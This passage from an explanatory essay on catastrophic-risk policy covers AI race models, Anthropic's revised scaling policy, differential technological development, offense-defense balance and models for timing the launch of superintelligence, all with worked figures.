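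The comparison assumes that decisions would still take as long as they do now. Officials could use AI to draft laws, check compliance and test proposals, which would speed up some of the work. But people would still have to form opinions, trust each other and vote, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that institutions would keep up on their own. They recommend preparing for some of the challenges in advance. The argument also depends on their forecast of a century's worth of progress in a decade. Factories, clinical trials and construction could slow progress well before it reached that rate.

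In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting access to a dangerous AI capability gets harder as more developers can reproduce it. So they recommend also reducing the harm it does once it has spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The length of this buffer depends on how fast the capability gets cheaper, which can differ from how fast the leading developers advance.

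A buffer is useful only if people recognize that it has begun. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act when its models crossed certain capability thresholds. The models came close to some of these thresholds, but the company could not tell from its tests whether they had crossed them. On biological weapons, it no longer had a strong argument that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. This uncertainty weakened the case for collective action and left no clear moment at which to respond.

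### Racing to finish first

Competition gives people a reason not to use the time they have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the same mathematics could describe other technologies with a large prize for finishing first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures their enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

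Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

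"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to speed gained by skipping precautions, and enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning. If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and its own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins.

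The calculation is different if every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and has safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's project has a 30 per cent chance of success. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance doubles to 60 per cent.

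The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. A higher μ, which means that skill matters more relative to recklessness, also lowers it. Having fewer teams usually helps, except when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, if μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

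In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But this is a poor argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need, and regulators can't enforce rules on projects they don't know about.

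The model leaves out repeated choices, learning from accidents, precautions that improve a product, and rules imposed from outside the race. It also doesn't represent the passage of time, so it explains why competitors might hurry but not how the general pace of technology affects them.

### A pledge that depends on rivals

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is a real case to compare with the model. In May 2025, it required the company to pause training until stronger security was in place if a new AI model matched or exceeded one that needed it. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the general commitment to pause.

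The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

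An appendix specifies when Anthropic would still delay development. If the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards that it had yet to match.

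The first condition closely resembles the model's result for a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability, where the leader can be more cautious when it is further ahead. The second is meant to make restraint mutual, so that nobody loses ground by being careful. Both require evidence that would be hard to get when several companies release comparable systems within months of each other, so the written commitments to delay would rarely apply in a close race.

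The change was smaller than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that an earlier version of the policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They write that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if others were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The company did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

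Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They add that Anthropic had a reason under the old rules not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger because it would have required a sacrifice, unlike publishing a risk report.

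The case is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because a company that simply wanted to keep selling its products would have given the same explanation. The policy also allowed restraint. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in any circumstances, and it later delayed a training run by six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

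Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The model omits this force, but in its terms, some precautions would help a team win. Amodei concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals also copy the race to superintelligence. Both effects probably exist, and Amodei's anecdotes about hiring can't establish which is larger. His mechanism is also likely to spread easy and popular precautions more readily than ones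 that would make a company lose its lead.

### Fragility without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher David Manheim suggests that civilization might become easier to destroy even if no single invention is to blame. As an economy grows more complex, its parts depend more on each other, and competition rewards firms for cutting the spare capacity that would contain a failure. He argues that this fragility could be inevitable as technology advances, which would make it a special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world.

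Suppose that civilization relies on 100 systems, such as electricity, payments and shipping, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If any one failure brings down all the others, the chance of collapse is about 9.5 per cent a year. If each system has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. But any one backup would go unused in most years, so an accountant reviewing it would usually see only its cost.

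Speed matters because people need time to discover how systems depend on one another. A hundred systems can interact in 4,950 pairs, and 200 systems in 19,900. If engineers can examine only a fixed number of connections a year, rapid growth leaves more connections untested. Slowing down would reduce new fragility only if people used the extra time to find weak points and restore spare capacity, and it would not remove fragility that already exists.

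In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The episode supports Manheim's point that failures can spread widely without anyone intending harm, but most of the machines were working again within days. Interdependence also often protects people, as when a country imports food after a failed harvest. Manheim's hypothesis requires a failure so broad that nobody outside it can help, and so deep that people can't restart the systems they need for repairs. Such a failure seems possible, but it is much harder to demonstrate than that systems share weak points.

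If he is right, watching individuals more closely would do little good, because a catastrophe could happen without anyone attacking. A stronger world authority could mandate spare capacity, though it might also become another system that everything else depended on.

### How delay can backfire

Slower adoption can also slow learning. Some harms are rare rather than delayed, so people discover them only after many have used a technology. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people must take it for doctors to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death. That takes 30 years if 1,000 patients take the drug each year, but only one year if 30,000 do, although about three of them will die that year.

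Commercial flying became much safer partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. That kind of learning requires accidents that are small compared with the whole industry. Aviation's record is therefore a strong argument for letting people use technologies whose failures stay local, but a very weak one for experimenting with a pathogen that could spread worldwide. For technologies in between, limited use over a long period can reveal some delayed harms before many people are exposed, but it will miss the rarest harms.

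Delay can also let unused capability build up. Suppose governments ban a dangerous computing technique for four years, while the computing power available to a typical user continues to double every year for other reasons. When the ban ends, the technique's first users jump straight to 16 times the original power. Without a ban, people would have seen its effects at two, four and eight times the original power, and might have noticed a problem early. Japan's rearmament after 1853 was a similar jump, because foreign weapons had kept improving while Japan held back.

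This objection is weaker if the restriction also slows the growth of computing power, because there is then less to release at the end. Some of that growth might stop anyway if the banned use was a main reason for investing in it. Governments could also lift the ban in stages. If they allowed usable computing power to double every six months, the 16-fold increase would take two years, with time to test each stage. But rivals would press for faster release throughout, and the agreement would have to hold when breaking it offered the greatest advantage. If nobody had used the four-year delay to build defences, people would face the original danger with 16 times as much computing power available.

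## Developing protective technologies first

A delay is worth much more if people use it to build defences. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay the development of new biological weapons for as long as possible.

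Bostrom did not want to rely on bans, because he thought nobody could fully enforce one on a technology that was profitable and needed neither rare materials nor large factories. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He suspects that opponents of nuclear power stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. This correction seems fair, and it fits Bostrom's definition of differential technological development, half of which is about slowing dangerous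 technologies.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for governments, companies and research funders. They took clean energy as their model, because it lowers the risk from fossil fuels by replacing them. A forum summary of the paper divides technologies into four categories:

| Category | Effect on risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
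| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | A method of making a virus more contagious |
| Safety | Modifies a dangerous technology to make it safer | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying its source | Faster detection of new diseases |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Refrigerants that replaced CFCs |

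The original version of the paper called this a principle of responsible innovation. By December 2023 Sandbrink and colleagues were presenting it more modestly, as a way to find options that governments should then judge more broadly. The change was sensible because a technology can lower one risk while raising another. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a vaccine carried by a virus that spreads by itself among wild animals. The vaccine could stop diseases before they reached people, but engineering viruses to spread is itself a biosecurity risk. Sandberg would rather find a way to deliver the vaccine without a virus.

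### Why order matters even if everything gets invented

Differential technological development is compatible with the view that people will eventually invent everything possible. Suppose that a new weapon arrives in 2050 and a reliable defence in 2060, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year between those dates. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If researchers finish the defence six years earlier, it falls to about 8 per cent. If they finish before 2050, it falls to zero, even though the world has the same two inventions by 2060 in every case.

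Bostrom adds that timing determines what kind of society a technology arrives in. If civilization is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, people have a reason to postpone the worst ones even when no particular defence is on the way.

Sandberg imagines two histories in which the protective technology came first. In one, people develop vaccines before they cross oceans, which prevents the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. In the other, they develop space rockets before nuclear weapons and might have settlements off the planet by the time a nuclear war is possible. The vaccine history is fairly plausible, although somebody would have had to bring the vaccine and share it. A Spanish expedition did carry smallpox vaccine across the Atlantic in 1803, five years after Edward Jenner published his discovery. The rocket history is much less plausible, because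 rockets first reached orbit in 1957 and still nobody is close to building a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.

He also points out that some inventions, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, were possible long before anyone built them. Funders could look for protective technologies that are already possible but haven't been built. Starting early also matters because people often resist safety measures that arrive late. American forces began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the military resented them, and some of the codes may have been all zeros.

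### When protection falls behind

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, faster technological growth makes survival impossible. If the hazard rate starts at a more realistic 1 per cent a year, the example becomes:

$$\delta=0.01\,A\,x,\qquad A=(1+t)^k,\qquad x=(1+t)^{-2}$$

Here *t* is the number of years from now, *k* sets how fast dangerous technology, *A*, grows, and *x* is the share of the danger that remains after people have taken protective measures. The cumulative risk is:

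$$0.01\int_0^\infty(1+t)^{k-2}\,dt=\frac{0.01}{1-k}\quad\text{if } k<1$$

If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 0.02. If *k* is 1 or more, it is infinite.

| Years from now | Chance of survival if *k* = 0.5 | If *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.2% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 14% |
| Forever | 98.0% | 0 |

People in the faster world could easily miss the problem, because their hazard rate also falls every year, from 1 per cent at the start to 0.1 per cent after 99 years. By then the slower world's rate is 0.001 per cent, a hundred times lower, and only the slower world's rate is falling fast enough.

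If protection speeds up so that *x* shrinks as (1 + *t*) to the power of −3, while *k* stays at 1.5, the cumulative risk is 0.02 again and the chance of survival returns to 98 per cent. In general, the exponent for protection must exceed *k* by more than 1 to keep the cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this example as an extreme, and real governments do respond to new dangers, though slowly. It is still the strongest argument for differential development, because it shows survival depending on how fast protection improves relative to danger.

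### How attack and defence change with investment

The example assumes that people can tell protective technology from dangerous technology. Both sides in a conflict often use the same tools, and who benefits depends on how much each has already invested. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a model of software flaws to study this.

Suppose a program contains *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, and a defender finds and repairs *D*. If they search independently, the defender has already repaired a fraction *D*/*N* of the flaws the attacker finds. The number the attacker can still use is:

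$$S=A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They find the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front that an attacker can exploit, while large armies fill the front. They suggest defence against drone swarms may also follow this pattern, but missile defence probably does not.

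Programmers keep adding flaws to software, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. But if attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

The formula also suggests why biology may be different. If *N* is a million and each side finds 1,000 weaknesses, the attacker can still use 999 of the ones it found. More investment keeps helping the attacker until the defender has searched a large share of the possible weaknesses. Someone designing pathogens may have an enormous number of variations to choose from, while a typical vaccine protects against one disease.

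Repairs are also much slower in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within hours, although their owners may not install it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Researchers have to test a vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to inject them one at a time. A year after regulators first authorized Covid-19 vaccines, about half the world's people had not completed a first course.

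Defenders against biological threats do better with measures that don't depend on which pathogen appears. Cleaning the air removes a familiar virus and an engineered one in much the same way, so defenders don't have to list the threats in advance.

### When publishing helps defenders

The same differences affect whether scientists should publish dangerous knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication can help both attackers and defenders. They argue that which side benefits more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway.

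Two cases with invented numbers show how much these factors matter. Suppose attackers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a software flaw by themselves, and publication would reveal it to every attacker but let defenders protect 80 per cent of computers before an attack. Publication then lowers an average computer's chance of being exposed to an attacker who knows the flaw from 90 to 20 per cent. Now suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of discovering by themselves how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and publication would let governments protect only 5 per cent of people in time. Publication then raises an average person's chance of exposure from 10 to 95 per cent.

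Security researchers can improve the odds further by telling the software's maker about a flaw first. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This gives the defence a head start, so it is differential development on a small scale. It works because a single company can repair the flaw for everyone who uses the software.

Biologists who discover a danger often have nobody to tell who could fix it. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, had made it deadly even to some vaccinated mice. Publishing the result warned health authorities that such a change was possible, but did not provide a general remedy.

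Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence, and cannot assume that publishing their own work will also favour defence. A paper on generating convincing fake video may help someone build a detector, but no software update will make every viewer use it. Researchers need separate evidence about each kind of result, since a paper on making AI systems safer is very different from one on making them better at hacking. The argument doesn't imply that they should keep their work secret.

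### Defensive acceleration

*Beyond Defensive Technology* credits a recent version of the idea, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin proposed it in November 2023 as an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to letting a central authority control what people develop. He wanted to speed up defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, as long as they did not concentrate power. One of his examples was Switzerland, a decentralized country whose mountains have helped it defend itself. An air filter fits d/acc better than a worldwide surveillance system does, because people can use a filter without trusting whoever is in charge.

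Some of these defences now exist, and a few have been tested. Balvi, a fund that Buterin set up, has supported research on cleaning indoor air with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but hardly penetrates skin. In a test published in 2022, five lamps in a room-sized chamber reduced the level of live airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent. The chamber already had three air changes an hour, and ventilation alone would have needed another 184 to achieve the same reduction, leaving 3/(3 + 184), or about 1.6 per cent, of the bacteria.

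Cleaner air may prevent far fewer infections than this suggests, because people also infect each other at close range and in other rooms. A randomized trial of ultraviolet units in four South Australian aged-care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison. A secondary analysis estimated a reduction of about 12 per cent. A reduction that small would not stop a severe pandemic by itself, although the units covered only part of each home.

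Monitoring for pathogens has given useful warnings. Between September 2021 and January 2022, an American programme tested volunteers arriving at four airports. It found two new forms of the Omicron variant of Covid-19, one seven days and the other 43 days before anyone else reported them in the United States. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that responds a week earlier faces a quarter as many, but an early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The programme was also looking for variants of a known virus, and finding an unknown pathogen requires much broader genetic sequencing.

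Automated software repair has the most impressive figures. In August 2025, seven AI-based systems competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organizers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. If defenders could find the same share, 77 per cent, of all flaws in ordinary software, they would be well past the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and attackers can use similar systems without writing or installing any repairs.

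Encryption may be the closest match to Bostrom's original idea. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Sandberg calls the effort to replace that encryption in time a clear example of differential development. The American standards agency published its first replacement methods in August 2024, and by late 2025 they protected more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company. No quantum computer could yet break the old methods. But the defence is only partly early, because spies can store messages encrypted with the old methods now and read them once they have such a computer.

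### Telling protection from danger

Encryption is unusually easy to classify as defensive. Nielsen has met well-informed people who call the same technology obviously defensive and others who call it obviously offensive. Even a missile shield can favor the attacker. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks first, 900 missiles get through. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, the shield can stop all 100 that remain. The shield therefore protects its owner mainly when the owner starts the war, and the rival has more reason to strike before the shield is ready.

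*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a forum essay, uses the example of missile defence to argue that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. This is a strong objection to defensive acceleration between rival states, but a much weaker one when the threat is disease or a small group of attackers. The essay accepts that some defensive work on biotechnology and AI is very promising. Cleaner air in schools, for example, would threaten hardly any neighbouring country. As Nielsen points out, even vaccines can help an attacker who keeps them for its own side. Governments can reduce that danger by sharing them.

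People have also misjudged technologies badly. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. Bostrom's own examples are open to dispute. In 2002 he recommended surveillance to reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

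Sandberg replies that prediction is often, but not always, unreliable. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy of a nuclear weapon, or when a technology improves or spreads gradually. He recommends protective technologies that act directly on the problem and have results people can measure without much dispute. Air disinfection and software repair meet this standard much better than brain implants that might help people keep up with AI. Nielsen also proposes that independent reviewers regularly reassess whether a project still reduces risk.

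Another difficulty is that a defense sometimes depends on the technology that creates the danger. The tools that make it easier to build a virus from its genetic sequence also help scientists develop vaccines quickly. Slowing all uses of such tools could leave people less protected, so a funder has to compare particular uses, not just whole fields.

Another reply to defensive acceleration is that attack and defence tend to stay in balance without help. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued this partly from records of deaths in war, which show no clear trend over several centuries. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Deaths could be low because defence is easy, or because everyone is too afraid of retaliation to attack. The record also covers hardly any weapons that a small group could use to kill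 millions.

### Who pays for protection

Companies usually earn more by making a technology powerful than by protecting people from rare disasters. Nielsen treats this as a central problem. He wants a liberal society to change its institutions, including the market, so that they strongly favour protective technology without giving up liberal values, but he doesn't claim to know how.

Substitutes have an advantage here because customers want them anyway. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 per cent. Governments subsidized early buyers, but solar power is now cheap enough in many places for people to choose it without caring about the climate. Substitutes are therefore especially useful against Type-2b vulnerabilities, where many people each do a little harm for a small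 saving.

Defences against rare catastrophes need a different source of money. Governments can guarantee a market, as donors did in 2009 by committing $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Governments can also require protection, as building codes require fire exits.

Sandberg adds that protective projects don't need everyone's approval. If each of ten funders has an independent 20 per cent chance of recognizing a good project, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. This turns the unilateralist's curse into an advantage, but only if the project is protective. Having ten funders also makes a harmful project that looks protective more likely to be funded, and some scientists have defended making viruses more dangerous as a way to prepare for pandemics.

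### When attack keeps its advantage

Bostrom concedes that differential development cannot by itself solve a long-lasting vulnerability. Protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or attack may keep its advantage even after people have developed every possible defence. In the "easy nukes" scenario, no amount of research before 1933 would have produced a way to stop a nuclear explosion in a city. Trying to develop protective technologies first would then do nothing, and slowing the dangerous one would only postpone the disaster.

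Bostrom still thinks buying a little time can help. Partial defences can make an attack less deadly or give governments longer to respond, and nobody can know that a complete defence is impossible until researchers have looked for one. Researchers may also find better ways to detect secret weapons programmes, and Bostrom counts these detection methods among the technologies most worth promoting. Detection could help governments stop people from building a weapon, although it wouldn't stop a finished weapon from working.

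## When to build superintelligence, and whether to pause

Delaying a dangerous technology gives people time to reduce the danger, but if the technology would also save lives, some people will die waiting for it. Researchers have analyzed this trade-off most fully for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. It might kill everyone, but it might also cure most diseases and make people much richer. How long people should wait for it depends on how fast the danger shrinks during the delay and whose losses from the delay count.

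### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, δ. In his first model, society should keep using the AI as long as:

$$\delta\,v(c)<g$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v*(*c*) is about 6. The left side is the expected loss of life from another year of using the AI, and the right side is the extra consumption.

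With growth of 10 per cent, society should never switch the AI on if the risk is above about 1.7 per cent a year. If the risk is 1 per cent, society should use the AI until people are rich enough for the ratio to reach 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years to use the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
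|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times as high | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

Jones gives the figures for 1, 2 and 3. The figures for 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat as a central estimate, follow from his formulas.

If γ is 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the best length of time to use the AI drops from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so someone with a γ of 1 can't use the model to work out even roughly what to do. Someone with a higher γ should be cautious at either level of risk.

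In a second model, the danger is a pure transition risk. The AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones includes an extreme case as well, a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking, again with figures for 1.5 from his formulas:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
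|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is only slightly better than fast growth. Longer lives matter far more than extra consumption. A lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so people can trade one directly against the other, however rich they are.

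Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and the AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a future that counts for more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too.

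That last figure assumes that the only alternative to using the AI now is never improving the death rate. If people could have the same medicine 20 years later at much lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the danger. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that some pause is best for certain values.

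### A patient deciding on surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about how long to wait before building superintelligence. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI development often make, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

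He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. The restriction is striking because his earlier writing on existential risk gave great weight to the distant future. He doesn't claim that this perspective is the correct moral view.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

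$$(1-p)\times\text{life expectancy afterwards}>\text{life expectancy without it}$$

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the age of a typical person (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The condition becomes (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

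The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, since even 400 years would give a limit of 90 per cent. But the argument depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

### How long safety research is worth waiting for

In practice, people could launch later, after researchers had made the system safer. Bostrom therefore lets *p* shrink by a fixed proportion each year. On his assumptions, it is worth waiting a little longer as long as:

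$$kp+m_1>m_0(1-p)$$

The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch (one in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (one in 1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces *p*. Waiting a year lowers the risk of the launch by about *kp*. It also gives people one more year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of the life they hope for afterwards, which is *m*₁. On the other side is the chance that a person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded. People should launch when the two sides are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to:

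$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

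(Bostrom prints 14.3 years where the table has 31, but his own assumptions give 31.)

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and when it is very slow, because people would die before it helped them. Waits are longest when the speed is in between. The most disturbing result is that if research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, people should accept an even chance of killing everyone rather than wait at all.

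Bostrom then supposes that people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, caring less about later years simply because they are later. Most of the 1,400 years lose nearly all their value, and the largest acceptable risk without any safety progress drops from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, people should be less willing to wait.

He also allows for the possibility that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even with $10,000 added. These are the best waits when the risk starts at 50 per cent:

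| Assumptions | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | None | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years mattering less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, these changes move the best date by less than five years. If it removes 1%, the best date could be anywhere from now to three decades away, depending on attitudes that reasonable people disagree about. The model is therefore most useful if safety research works fairly well, but nobody has measured how well it works.

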